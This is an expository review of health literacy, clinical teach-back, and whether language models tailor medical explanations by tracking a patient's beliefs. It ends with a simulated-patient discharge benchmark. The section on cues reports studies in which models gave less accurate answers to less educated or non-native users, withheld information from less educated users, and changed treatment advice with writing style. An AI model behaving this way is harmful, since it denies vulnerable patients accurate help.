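# Health-literacy tailoring and teach-back as tests of whether AI models track what a patient knows

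## Health literacy, teach-back and the false-belief test

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Because it varies a great deal, a clinician who explains well works out what the patient already understands, fits the explanation to that, and then checks whether the patient understood it. Many clinicians check by teach-back. They ask patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard, and then re-explain whatever went wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also tailor explanations and use teach-back. They may do so by tracking what a particular patient believes, or merely by reacting to features of the patient's text. The false-belief task, an experiment from child psychology, offers a way to distinguish these two possibilities.

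### Measuring health literacy

The definition comes from *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, by the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). ODPHP's earlier definition was based on the capacity to obtain, process and understand basic health information, while the current one emphasizes using it. ODPHP also defines organizational health literacy as the degree to which organizations enable people to obtain, understand and use this information, so a patient's confusion no longer counts as the patient's shortcoming alone.

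The common tests cover much less ground than the definition. The Center for Health Care Strategies, in *Identifying Limited Health Literacy*, describes two of the best known. REALM-R measures whether someone can read common medical words. TOFHLA measures reading and numeracy with medical scenarios, and sorts people into inadequate, marginal and adequate. Tufts Medicine's *Health Literacy Tool Shed*, a catalogue of such instruments, adds how they work: in the REALM style people pronounce words, and in the TOFHLA style they pick the word that best completes a sentence. One can of course pronounce "hypertension" perfectly and have no idea what it is. Other researchers let people rate themselves, as in the European survey of 2019–2021 from which the OECD reports results for 15 countries. (Readability formulas are a different thing again, since they score the text and not the reader.)

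The standard US estimate of how common low health literacy is still comes from a 2003 national assessment. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) reported that 14 percent of adults were at the lowest level, Below Basic, and another 22 percent were at Basic. In total, 36 percent were below Intermediate, the level that included the majority of adults. The assessment covered only written material. In *Health Literacy*, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) describes the skill it measured as reading and understanding everyday health information.

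NCES published a sample question whose correct answer was that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Only 10 percent of adults at Below Basic gave that answer, compared with 71 percent at Basic, 94 percent at Intermediate and everyone at Proficient. The level is therefore a good guide to how likely people are to know this fact, but a much poorer guide to whether a particular person knows it, since 29 percent of adults at Basic did not answer correctly. A clinician who knew a patient's score would still not know the patient's knowledge state, which is what the patient knows, does not know and wrongly believes about particular facts.

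### The teach-back loop

Guidance from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, sets out the steps of teach-back. In an invented example, a doctor has prescribed a daily tablet for a patient's high blood pressure. She explains one small part of the plan before checking his understanding, because AHRQ advises against leaving the check until the end of the visit. She then asks what he will tell his partner about the visit, presenting the question as a check on her own explanation. He answers that he will take a tablet whenever his head starts to hurt.

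Now she has to assess his answer. He has remembered the tablet but misunderstood it, and his mistake suggests he thinks he can feel high blood pressure. Repeating "one a day" more slowly would not correct that belief. AHRQ advises explaining differently at this point, so she tells him that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and that he needs the tablet even on days when he feels fine. Then she asks again, and they repeat the process until he can describe the plan correctly in his own words.

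Teach-back depends heavily on patients using their own words, because those who repeat the clinician's may not have understood them. AHRQ lets patients consult a handout, since the clinician isn't testing their memory, but not read it back verbatim. Many patients who correctly state when and how much medicine they will take still make mistakes when the clinician asks them to demonstrate the dose, so AHRQ pairs teach-back with a "show-me" version.

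Asking "Do you understand?" is no substitute for teach-back because, according to AHRQ's *Tool: Teach-Back*, some patients only think they understand and others are too embarrassed to admit that they do not. Both groups answer "yes", as do patients who did understand, so the clinician learns very little from it. In the talk *Does that make sense?*, Coleman (2026), a professor of family medicine, makes the same criticism of nods and murmurs of assent, silence after "Do you have any questions?", and satisfaction surveys, in which well over 90 percent of patients report that staff usually or always explained things clearly. In a study by Coleman and a co-author, still under review at the time of the talk, all 50 hospital whiteboards examined had at least one undefined jargon term, and 55 percent of the patients had trouble with a term.

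Clinicians also use teach-back less than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, cites a 2019 study of medical residents who believed they used it 60 percent of the time. The true figure was 2.5 percent, which rose to 53 percent after training. ODPHP reports that 26.6 percent of US adults in 2017 and 23.6 percent in 2023 said a provider had asked them to describe how they would follow instructions. The national target is 32.2 percent.

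### The evidence with human clinicians

Schillinger and colleagues (2003), in *Closing the loop*, taped visits between 38 primary care physicians at a public hospital and 74 patients who had diabetes and low functional health literacy. The physicians checked patients' recall or understanding of new concepts in 12 of 61 visits, and for 15 of 124 new concepts. Patients whose physician had checked were more likely to have a hemoglobin A1c below the group's mean, which indicates better control of blood sugar over the preceding weeks and months. The odds ratio was 8.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 74.9. Adjusting for other variables raised the ratio to 15.15 and widened the interval to 2.07–110.78.

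These effects are very large and their intervals very wide, as one would expect when only twelve visits include a check. The study is also observational. A single taped conversation can hardly have determined a patient's blood sugar over months, so at best the check reflects a physician's general habits, and physicians who habitually check may differ in other ways. The counts of how rarely physicians checked look more reliable than the link to glycemic control.

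The literature on heart failure is larger. *Effectiveness of discharge education using teach-back method on readmission* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2023) pooled six studies of varying quality and found lower odds of readmission after teach-back (odds ratio 0.40, 95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.94). *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) mapped 18 studies, 13 of them on heart failure, and reached more cautious conclusions. The large falls in readmission came from programmes that combined teach-back with other changes to discharge and follow-up; in one, the 30-day rate fell from 27.0 to 10.2 percent. Without those other changes, the effect mostly disappeared. In one study, patients who gave correct teach-back answers in hospital were not significantly less likely to return within 30 days. Knowledge and self-care improved fairly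 consistently.

These results support teach-back as a sensible way to find out and improve what patients understand, but they are not enough to show that it keeps patients out of hospital. They also don't show which part of the process helps, a gap that matters more when the explainer is a machine. AHRQ notes that restating the information also helps to fix it in the patient's mind. If rehearsal accounts for most of the gain, a clinician could get much of the benefit by asking the question and repeating the leaflet, without ever working out what the patient had misunderstood. Good outcomes alone would therefore be weak evidence that the explainer, human or machine, had tracked what the patient understood.

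### The false-belief task, and its counterpart in the clinic

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version of the task in 1983. An experimenter tells a child a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

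The right answer is the cupboard where Maxi left the chocolate. Three-year-olds tend to point to where it is now, and most children get it right a few years later. To succeed, a child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is, and use his belief to predict what he will do. His belief has to be false, because if his mother hadn't moved the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by pointing to it without thinking about what Maxi believes.

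In the clinic, the care plan corresponds to the real kitchen, and the patient's version of the plan corresponds to Maxi's belief. In the blood pressure case, the plan is one tablet every day, and the patient's version is one tablet per headache. The doctor must keep track of both. If she considers only the plan, she will predict that he takes his tablet tomorrow morning, which is the three-year-old's mistake. If she adopts his version, she will advise him on which headaches to take a tablet for. She needs to know how the two differ to decide what to say next. As with Maxi, we cannot tell from patients who got everything right whether she was tracking beliefs.

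The parallel is imperfect, mostly because the doctor's task is harder. The child hears exactly how Maxi came to be mistaken and has only two cupboards to choose from. The doctor has a sentence or two from the patient, which could fit any number of mistaken ideas, and she has to change the belief as well as predict from it. However, the child can solve the story without thinking about belief, by assuming that people look where they last put things. Language models may use the same shortcut when they answer such stories correctly.

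### Three accounts of what a language model does

Suppose the patient types his answer to a chatbot instead: "i take one of the presure pills wen my head hurts". The chatbot replies in short, plain sentences and explains that he should take the tablet every day. At least three different processes could have produced this reply.

One possible explanation for a model's tailored answers is cue-following. A cue is a feature of the text, such as spelling, vocabulary or a stated job, that correlates with what the writer knows. A cue-following model adapts to these features directly, without first forming an estimate of the patient. It associates misspelled questions with simple answers, and sentences that tie blood pressure tablets to headaches with sentences that correct them. The model could instead use a reader profile, an internal representation of the kind of person asking, perhaps a novice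 with little schooling, and adjust its answers to suit. Finally, it might have a knowledge-state model, which represents the patient's specific beliefs separately from what is true.

Whether a model tracks what a patient knows affects how well it can teach, because an explanation in a suitable tone can still leave the patient's mistake uncorrected. It also bears on whether a system built for medicine has learned to model people, which some AI safety arguments treat as a capability in its own right.

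The difference between a patient's profile and what the patient knows resembles Gena's (2026) distinction, in *Mind Modeling*, between profiling users and keeping revisable hypotheses about their minds. Her example is a care robot whose elderly user hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. A profiler might record this as poor adherence. Gena would have the robot keep three hypotheses open: the user believes the dose is already taken, has forgotten or is unsure, or is avoiding the subject. The robot would then ask a question that helps to decide between them. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiments, but it explains that such hypotheses would be useful because the same behaviour calls for different responses depending on the belief behind it.

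Human clinicians also seem to rely on patient profiles. In ODPHP's 2023 figures, 40.8 percent of adults who had not finished high school said a provider had asked how they would follow instructions, compared with 19.4 percent of those with a four-year degree. Clinics that serve different patients may have different routines, so the gap may not come from individual doctors' judgments about their patients. Still, it is at odds with AHRQ's advice to use teach-back with everyone and Coleman's warning that fluent speech can hide a lack of understanding.

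The accounts predict different replies when the cues in a patient's writing do not match what the patient believes. Suppose a retired nurse writes, in faultless clinical prose, that she takes her antihypertensive when she has a headache. If the model relies on a reader profile, it should pitch the reply to an expert and may well pass over an error that experts seldom make. If it tracks her knowledge state, it should correct the error, as it did for the man who could not spell "pressure", though perhaps in different words. If that man describes the plan correctly but still misspells words, a model that follows cues, or has profiled him as a novice, is liable to lecture him anyway.

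Cue-following and a profile are harder to tell apart by reading replies. If the model has a profile, different cues (a job, a spelling mistake, a naive question) should feed the same estimate of what the patient knows and shift the replies in the same way, and one strong cue should be able to offset another. If the model only follows cues, each cue could have a separate effect. A shift that persists over several turns is weaker evidence of a profile than it would be in a doctor, because the model can reread the earlier messages instead of having to remember them.

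For the same reason, correcting a patient's false statement is weak evidence that a model tracks his beliefs, because the statement is on the screen and contradicts medical text. A better test asks the model to predict something the patient never wrote, such as what he will do tomorrow if he wakes up feeling well. A knowledge-state model predicts that he will skip the tablet, even though he would take it under the plan and in most text about such plans. It should also update his beliefs one at a time. When he restates the daily dose correctly, the model should stop correcting the dose but keep correcting his belief that he can double up after a missed day, whereas a profile can only move him slightly from novice towards expert. If his daughter joins the chat and has the plan right, the model should not attribute her beliefs to him.

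More than one of these accounts could be true of the same model. It could take its tone from cues, its level of detail from a profile and its corrections from a representation of the patient's beliefs. A cue-follower with enough cues can also match a knowledge-state model on any fixed list of cases, so passing a test is stronger evidence of a knowledge-state model when the cases are unlike those in the training text. Researchers can also examine the numbers a language model computes while it reads the patient's message, which they can't do with a doctor. If the model has a knowledge-state model, those numbers should include a representation of what this patient believes about this fact, separate from the model's own record of what is true.

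## How models fit an explanation to a patient's apparent understanding

A model tailors a reply by changing its wording, content or order in response to cues in the patient's message or medical record that suggest how much he is likely to understand. A model with a reader profile first uses these cues to form an estimate of the patient, while a cue-following model responds to them directly. Either way, the tailoring can only be as good as the cues, so it matters how much a message reveals about its writer's health literacy.

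### How much a message reveals

Patients of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large US health system, can write to their doctors through an online portal. In *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, Balyan, Crossley and colleagues (2019) collected 283,216 of these messages from 6,941 patients with diabetes. These patients had also answered survey questions about their health literacy, such as how often they needed help reading health materials. The researchers combined each patient's messages, about 40 on average, into one file and computed 185 linguistic features. They used these features to train standard classifiers to predict whether the patient had reported limited or adequate literacy.

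The patients whom the classifiers marked as having limited health literacy wrote fewer words, repeated them more and chose more concrete ones. They also used more negative words, more third-person pronouns and fewer first-person pronouns. The researchers do not single out spelling, though it is perhaps the first thing a human reader would notice.

The three best classifiers, each trained on a slightly different scoring of the survey, correctly classified 61 to 64 percent of the patients held back for testing. That is only a little better than labeling every patient as having limited literacy. In one scoring, that label would have been right for 53 percent of patients, compared with the classifier's 61 percent. For the most accurate classifier, the published figures imply that labeling everyone this way would have come within three percentage points of its accuracy.

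Balyan and colleagues recommend a third version, which is better at ranking patients. Given one patient from each group, it puts them in the right order about three times in four. But at the study's cut-off, it identified only 47 percent of the patients with limited literacy, the group it was meant to find.

A later paper from the same project, *Developing and Testing Automatic Models of Patient Communicative Health Literacy* (2020), reports an accuracy of about 80 percent, but its classifier predicted experts' ratings of patients' literacy, which were based on how well the patients communicated in their messages. The gap of nearly 20 points suggests that text is a much better guide to how literate someone sounds than to how well they say they cope with health information. Some of the gap may come from the survey, since people do not always report their difficulties accurately.

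The weak classifiers still picked up a medically important difference. Of the patients whom the recommended version marked as limited, 5.1 percent had had a severe episode of low blood sugar, compared with 2.0 percent of the others. The patients marked as limited were also more often non-white (76 percent compared with 64), so a system that adjusts its answers to this kind of estimate will treat racial groups differently on average, even if its designers don't intend it to. A large language model can use much more of the information in a message than 185 features capture, and may well infer more from it, but it often has only one message, while these classifiers had forty.

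Clinicians also judge health literacy poorly, even with the patient in front of them. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *The Agreement between Patients’ and Healthcare Professionals’ Assessment of Patients’ Health Literacy*, found seven studies that compared clinicians' estimates with a test or questionnaire. In six of them, clinicians overestimated the literacy of 22 to 58 percent of the patients who had literacy needs. In one study, clinicians rated 90 percent of their patients as adequate, when only a little over 60 percent belonged in that category. Their ratings still matched the questionnaire for six patients in ten, but mostly because "adequate" was correct for most patients. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.03. The highest kappa in the review was 0.43.

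The direction of the error is less certain than its size. In *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy*, family doctors rated patients' health literacy lower than the patients themselves did in 39 percent of cases, higher in 23 percent, and the same in 38 percent.

One reason patients' understanding gets overestimated is that they hide what they don't understand. Most of the physicians interviewed for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy* admitted they had misjudged patients. One obstetrician said many people are very good at hiding whether they understand, and a cardiologist described patients who seem well informed but turn out to know much less. Hiding it is even easier in writing, where a patient can paste a sentence from a leaflet into the chat. The medical record usually won't show how much a patient understands either, because hospitals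 seldom record a standardized measurement of health literacy, as *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* points out.

### What cues do to the medical answer

A model should adapt some parts of its reply to cues from the patient. A patient who writes in short, plain sentences may well prefer to read them, but the model should not recommend different treatment because of how he writes. To test for this, researchers change other details of a case while keeping the clinical facts fixed, then compare the answers.

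*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applies this method to short clinical cases, altering the patient's gender, the style of the language or the format of the text while keeping the clinical content constant. The researchers gave the cases to both clinicians and language models. The models changed their treatment recommendations with gender and style more than the clinicians did.

The comparison with clinicians matters because the right amount of change may not be zero. If a patient describes his chest pain hesitantly, a doctor may reasonably want to examine him in person because the description is less reliable. If the models had shifted only as much as the doctors did, the shift could be defended as good practice. Changing the format is a weaker test because a different format can hide or downplay clinical information, in which case the facts have not really stayed the same.

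Results for one model may not apply to another. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares five models with physicians on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and of what kind. When the researchers removed the patient's gender from the cases, mean accuracy was 83.5 percent for the physicians, 82.8 for GPT-4o and 55.4 for DeepSeek. Gender isn't a literacy cue, and these figures show each model's accuracy, not how much removing gender affected the model. But the gap between models is wide enough that reports of findings about "language models" need to name the models tested.

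The study closest to health literacy is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), which measured the quality of answers in general, not only medical ones. The researchers varied the user's stated education, English proficiency and country of origin. Every model they tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for those with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often.

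The researchers suspect that training on human preferences may reward less accurate answers to such users, and they see a parallel with people's prejudice against non-native speakers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

Coming from outside the United States made much less difference when the user had more formal education. One would expect this offsetting if models build a profile of the user rather than follow cues, but the evidence is modest. A model might equally have learned what usually follows that combination of schooling and nationality, without estimating anything. Neither study tests whether a model represents what a user knows.

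Together with the Kaiser results, these findings make a fairly strong case against letting cues affect the substance of an answer. Writing style is a poor guide to self-reported literacy, so a model that responds strongly to style will often adjust its answers for the wrong people. The users who get less accurate answers are also the ones least able to notice.

### Wording, content and order

Changes of wording are the easiest to measure, and researchers mostly measure them with readability formulas. By one such formula, according to a count cited in *Language complexity of patient-physician chat communication on hypertension control*, 96.9 percent of English Wikipedia texts on diseases are difficult to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

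grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a leaflet has 100 words in 5 sentences, with 160 syllables. Its sentences average 20 words, which contributes 7.8, and its words average 1.6 syllables, which contributes 18.88. Subtracting 15.59 leaves a grade of 11.1, the level of a 16- or 17-year-old. Suppose an editor then splits the 5 sentences into 10 and swaps long words for short ones, reducing the syllables to 130. The two terms become 3.9 and 15.34, and the grade falls to about 3.7. Slightly more than half of that fall comes from shortening the sentences.

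Language models are good at simplifying patient materials when asked. *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Health Literacy* (Abeo, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies published up to April 2024. In one, ChatGPT lowered the reading level of orthopedic leaflets from between grades 9.5 and 12.6 to grade 5 or 6. In another, GPT-4 lowered surgical consent forms from grade 13.9 to 8.9. But only 5 of the 18 studies involved any participants, and only one measured an individual's health literacy.

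The formula counts lengths and nothing else. An editor could shuffle the words inside every sentence, or move the warning to the end of the page, and the grade would not change. Take the man with high blood pressure who swallows a tablet whenever his head hurts, and suppose a chatbot sends him this:

> Take one pill each day. Take it with water. Do not take two pills at once. Call us if you feel faint.

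These 22 words have 23 syllables and come out at grade −1.1, which is below the bottom of the scale. Every sentence is sensible, and he already knows about the pill. What he does not know is that his head is no guide to his blood pressure, and the text never mentions it. Compare a sentence that does:

> Most people cannot feel high blood pressure, so you need the tablet even on days when your head feels fine.

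That has 20 words and 25 syllables, which gives grade 7.0. The sentence that addresses his mistake scores eight grades higher than the four that don't. Splitting it in two would improve the score, but a model that aims for the lowest grade has no reason to include the point at all, because leaving out anything that takes a long sentence to explain lowers the grade.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula is a rough measure even of difficulty. Abeo and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated how hard doctors' messages were to read. The formula matched the experts' ratings 65.0 percent of the time, while a classifier that also used vocabulary and the links between sentences matched them 74.9 percent of the time.

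When a model simplifies a text, it can change the content for better or worse. A research group in Germany had GPT-4 turn hospital discharge letters into letters for patients. The standard letter listed the patient's drugs in a condensed table, and GPT-4 added an explanation in ordinary sentences of what each one was for. But it also left out 5 of the 72 points that physicians considered essential for patients to manage safely at home.

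The order of an explanation has had the least attention. For the man with the headaches, it makes sense to address the belief before the dose, because "every day" will make more sense to him once he knows he can't feel his blood pressure. Another patient who already knows this but has lost track of the dose needs only the explanation of the dose, so no general letter can suit both.

### What simpler text does for readers

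*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) reports the German trial. The 48 participants were standardized patients, people trained to play patients for medical teaching, and each took the role of someone with hypertension, type 2 diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. They read both the standard letter and GPT-4's version, in random order, and answered open questions in their own words with the letter still in view. Two clinicians scored the answers against the list of essential points without being told which letter each answer was based on.

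Participants fully stated 45.7 percent of the points after reading GPT-4's letter and 38.5 percent after reading the standard one. They missed 24.3 percent of the points with GPT-4's letter and 34.8 percent with the standard one. The gain was largest for medication, where the share of points fully stated rose from 50.8 to 66.9 percent, followed by follow-up appointments and similar tasks (39.2 to 49.4 percent). It was much smaller for lifestyle (39.7 to 42.6 percent) and for preventing complications, where the published counts imply a rise from about 27 to 30 percent. So GPT-4's plain letter helped most with facts that a reader can find and repeat, and less where the reader has to connect a symptom with an action, such as recognizing a tremor as low blood sugar and knowing what to do about it.

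The proportion of medically incorrect statements was low with both letters and did not differ significantly between them. The plain letter filled gaps in knowledge, but there is no sign that it removed false beliefs. Holderried and colleagues warn that scoring against a list of points may undercount misconceptions.

The participants had advantages that real patients lack. They were not ill or frightened, and 24 of the 38 whose education is known had a university degree. The main comparison also excluded the 5 points that GPT-4 had left out of the plain letter. Including them did not change the overall pattern, but a patient who received only that letter could not have learned them from it.

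In a second trial, simplified text improved people's confidence in their understanding. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments with 500 people each, one in people with symptoms of insomnia and the other in people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Participants read about a digital therapeutic, which is software that treats a condition, either in the manufacturer's words or in a version that GPT-4o had simplified to the reading level of a 10- or 11-year-old. On a scale from 0 to 4, the insomnia group's perceived understanding rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. The smokers' rose from 1.30 to 1.55 with the simplified text and from 1.32 to 1.35 with the original.

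Seo and colleagues asked no factual questions, so these are gains in how much people thought they understood. AHRQ's warning about patients who only think they understand applies here. The design also can't separate the effect of wording from that of layout, because GPT-4o's version had bold type and clear paragraphs, while the original was plain text. Even with the new wording and layout, readers' ratings stayed below the middle of the scale.

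Readability formulas measure only lengths, and readers' ratings of their own understanding may measure only confidence. Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found no notable correlation between the two in *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*. Patients at a German urology clinic asked a GPT-4 chatbot whatever they liked, by voice, before seeing their doctor. The researchers scored 231 conversations with the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which is 180 minus the average sentence length minus 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier text, and the recommended minimum for patient materials is 70. The chatbot averaged 43, yet 90.5 percent of the patients agreed that they had understood the technical language and 87.9 percent that they had understood the content.

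This result has several possible explanations. The patients listened as well as read, which may have made long sentences easier to follow. Most of them gave high ratings, which left little variation for a formula to predict. They may also have understood less than they believed. The researchers did not test what anyone had learned, so the study cannot show whether the formula or the patients' ratings were more accurate.

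### Stated labels and inferred levels

Neither trial involved tailoring in the strict sense. GPT-4 wrote one letter for each condition and GPT-4o wrote one text for each product, so everyone who got the simplified version read the same thing. The researchers' instructions set the reading level, and a model can follow an instruction to write for an 11-year-old without inferring anything about the person who will read the text.

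The model has to do slightly more with a stated label. If a user mentions that she is a nurse, or that she left school at 14, the model has to know what usually goes with that fact, but it doesn't have to detect the fact itself. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* shows that models respond to such labels, though in an unwelcome way.

Inferring a patient's level is harder because the model has only the patient's writing to go on. The style changes in *The MedPerturb Dataset* come closest to testing this. They changed the treatment the models recommended, but that isn't evidence that the models can adapt their explanations to suit people who write differently.

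The urology clinic study does not show whether the chatbot spoke more simply to some patients than to others. The setting was well suited to testing this, because nobody had prompted the chatbot to speak simply and the patients' education ranged from vocational training to higher academic degrees. Maywald and colleagues instead checked whether a patient's education predicted the ratings, and found that it did not. The chatbot's language was difficult on average, but an average of 43 could come from a chatbot that adjusted a good deal from a high starting level of difficulty or from one that did not adjust at all.

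OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests this kind of adjustment. It scores replies in health conversations against physician-written rubrics, and one of its themes is whether the communication fits the user's expertise. To do well, a model has to identify whether the user is a health professional or a layperson and choose its terms and level of detail to match. This is a more useful target than a reading grade because simpler replies are not always better. For example, a reply that explains to a cardiologist what blood pressure is would rightly lose marks.

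However, a score on this theme is weak evidence about what a model represents. The rubrics grade the reply, and a model can satisfy them by answering clinical vocabulary with clinical vocabulary, without estimating anything about the user. If a reply suited the retired nurse's background but did not correct her mistake about headaches, only a separate criterion would detect the omission.

### Plain language for everyone, or tailoring

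"Universal precautions" is the advice to use simple language with every patient instead of estimating each one's literacy. The case for it is partly that clinicians' estimates have a poor record, and partly that a patient may take the wrong dose if an explanation is too hard but loses only a little time if it is too simple. The advice has a further advantage for language models, because a system that speaks to everyone in the same way cannot give worse answers to people who spell badly.

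The case for tailoring is that patients differ in what they want as well as in what they can follow. *Deconstructing (e)health literacy* quotes a woman with breast cancer and a degree in life sciences who had been reading the research literature. She praised her oncologist because he saw at once from her questions how much she knew, and adjusted. She is one patient, but many like her would probably find a uniformly simple explanation frustrating and have to look elsewhere for the detail they need to make a decision.

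*Precision communication* (Schillinger, Duran and colleagues, 2021) compares the two strategies using 237,126 messages between doctors and 4,331 patients with diabetes at Kaiser. Classifiers labeled each patient's literacy as high or low based on the patient's messages, and each doctor's language to that patient as complex or simple. A survey had asked the patients how well their doctors and other providers explained things over the past 12 months.

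In the first results, plain language seems to help patients with low literacy, and the study detected no harm to those with high literacy. Patients with low literacy were more likely to report poor understanding when their doctor wrote to them in complex language (odds ratio 1.39, 95 percent interval 1.00 to 1.91), as happened to 53 percent of them. Patients with high literacy whose doctor wrote simply were not significantly worse off (odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.86 to 1.46).

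Schillinger and colleagues then took 420 doctors who each had at least two patients with low literacy and two without, and measured how far each doctor's pattern of language across patients was from two ideals: simple language for everyone, and simple language for patients with low literacy but complex language for the rest. Closeness to the first ideal had no significant relation to what patients understood. Patients in both groups understood more when their doctor was closer to the second. On a scale from 0 to 2, each extra point of distance from the second ideal raised the odds of poor understanding by 19 percent.

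These findings seem contradictory at first. The two ideals differ only in how a doctor writes to highly literate patients, and the level of language made no significant difference for those patients, yet doctors who varied it did better. Schillinger and colleagues suggest that tailoring reflects attunement, meaning that a doctor who matches each patient's language is probably reading the messages carefully. If so, the careful reading may be what helps patients, and the matching may be a by-product of it.

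The study can't exclude this because it is observational, and its authors note that matched language may be a marker for other things, such as a long relationship between doctor and patient. The language measure also doesn't account for meaning, so a doctor and a patient could match perfectly in complexity while misunderstanding each other about the tablets.

The distinction between matching the complexity of a patient's language and working out what the patient has understood may not matter much for human doctors, because those who do one tend to do the other. It matters a great deal for a language model, which can easily do the first without the second. The benefit that Schillinger and colleagues found for tailoring is therefore weak evidence that a model helps patients by adjusting its reading level to their writing style.

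The evidence seems to favour starting in plain language and adding detail for anyone who asks for it or whose questions clearly call for it. That avoids most of the harm from misjudging what a patient understands, and it would probably have suited the woman with the life sciences degree too. But both sides of this dispute are arguing about how simple the language should be. The man with the headaches would get a simple explanation under either policy, and neither would reveal his mistake unless something prompted him to describe how he takes his tablets.

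## How models conduct teach-back

A chatbot could ask the man with the headaches how he takes his tablets and then correct his mistakes. Researchers often test how well models teach by having them instruct a simulated patient, which is a second language model told to play a patient with a set background and personality. Three papers by an overlapping group of researchers do this for hospital discharge, when staff explain the diagnosis, drugs, warning signs and follow-up appointments to someone about to go home.

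### The educator and its patient

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses 320 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, with 20 cases from each of 16 groups of diagnoses. The patients were 18 to 65 years old, and none had a recorded psychiatric or cognitive diagnosis. The researchers assigned each case a persona with one of five personalities (neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious, or a "minimizer" who plays down symptoms), low or high health literacy, one of three education levels, and accurate, partial or poor recall of past medical history.

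Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct plays every patient, and its prompt describes the persona's behavior in detail. For example, a patient with low literacy cannot reliably interpret a prescription label and hides confusion by nodding or agreeing, and teach-back exists largely for patients like this.

The model under test plays the educator. Its prompt contains the discharge note, a list of twelve steps from greeting to closing summary, and a list of communication skills, such as using plain language, asking open-ended questions and confirming comprehension after each important point. A third model, Qwen3.5-9B, supervises the session and reviews every turn. When the simulated patient drifts out of character, the supervisor adds a correction to the patient's prompt or makes the patient redo the turn. It records the educator's faults but doesn't correct them. It normally ends the session once the educator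 has covered every topic and both sides have said goodbye.

The educator's prompt also includes the patient's education, health literacy and personality, with an instruction to adapt language and pace to them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can use these details, not whether it can infer a patient's literacy from the conversation. A hospital using an educator this way would first have to measure each patient's literacy, which hospitals seldom do.

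### Scoring the lesson

After each session, a judge model (Gemma-4-31B-it) answers up to 21 yes/no questions about what the educator covered. Six main questions, such as whether the conversation discussed the new drugs, have a weight of 1. Fifteen follow-up questions, such as whether the conversation gave the exact dose, have a weight of 0.5. The judge skips topics that the discharge note doesn't mention.

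topic score = weight of the applicable questions answered "yes" ÷ weight of all applicable questions

The questions on new drugs, for instance, are worth 3 points in total, with one point for discussing the drug and half a point each for its dose, route, frequency and side effects. An educator who discusses only the drug and its dose earns 1.5 points.

The second score measures how much the simulated patient learns from the lesson. The researchers first delete the diagnosis, treatments and medical history from the patient's prompt but keep the persona, so the patient should be able to name the diagnosis only if it came up in the conversation. With the whole conversation still in view, the patient then answers six open questions about the diagnosis, the treatment in hospital, the treatment afterwards, the follow-up appointments, the reasons to come back, and the medications. The judge compares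 each answer with the note and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0. The average is the comprehension score.

These scores could easily miss the headache patient's mistake. The medication question covers the name, dosage and route of each drug, but not when to take it. He could give the name, the strength and "by mouth", earn full marks, and still plan to take the tablet only when his head hurts. The educator would also get its half point for frequency if it had mentioned "once a day".

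### What DischargeBench found

Jang and colleagues ran eight models through all 320 cases five times each, which makes 12,800 sessions.

| Educator model | Topic coverage | Simulated comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.697 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.662 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.648 | 0.546 |
| MedGemma-27b-text-it | 0.628 | 0.500 |
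| MedGemma-4b-it | 0.581 | 0.423 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.563 | 0.447 |

GPT-5.5 was best on both measures. The two MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, did no better than general ones. The judge rated the conversations much higher than these scores would suggest, giving all three GPT models at least 4.87 out of 5 for responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance. GPT-5.5 also rarely gave unsafe advice (a rate of 0.0001) or harmful instructions that contradicted the note (0.0002). Even so, the conversations could leave out a good part of the plan.

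The topic scores are probably too harsh. One main question asks whether the educator discussed the procedures performed in hospital, but the benchmark applies it to every case that involved treatment. An educator therefore loses marks for not discussing an operation even when the patient only had antibiotics. The questions about care after discharge have similar wording, and educators earned credit on them only about a fifth of the time. The comprehension questions do not have this problem, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 on them is the better guide to how much it got across. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet reliable discharge educators, though they add that the eight they tested may not cover the full range available today.

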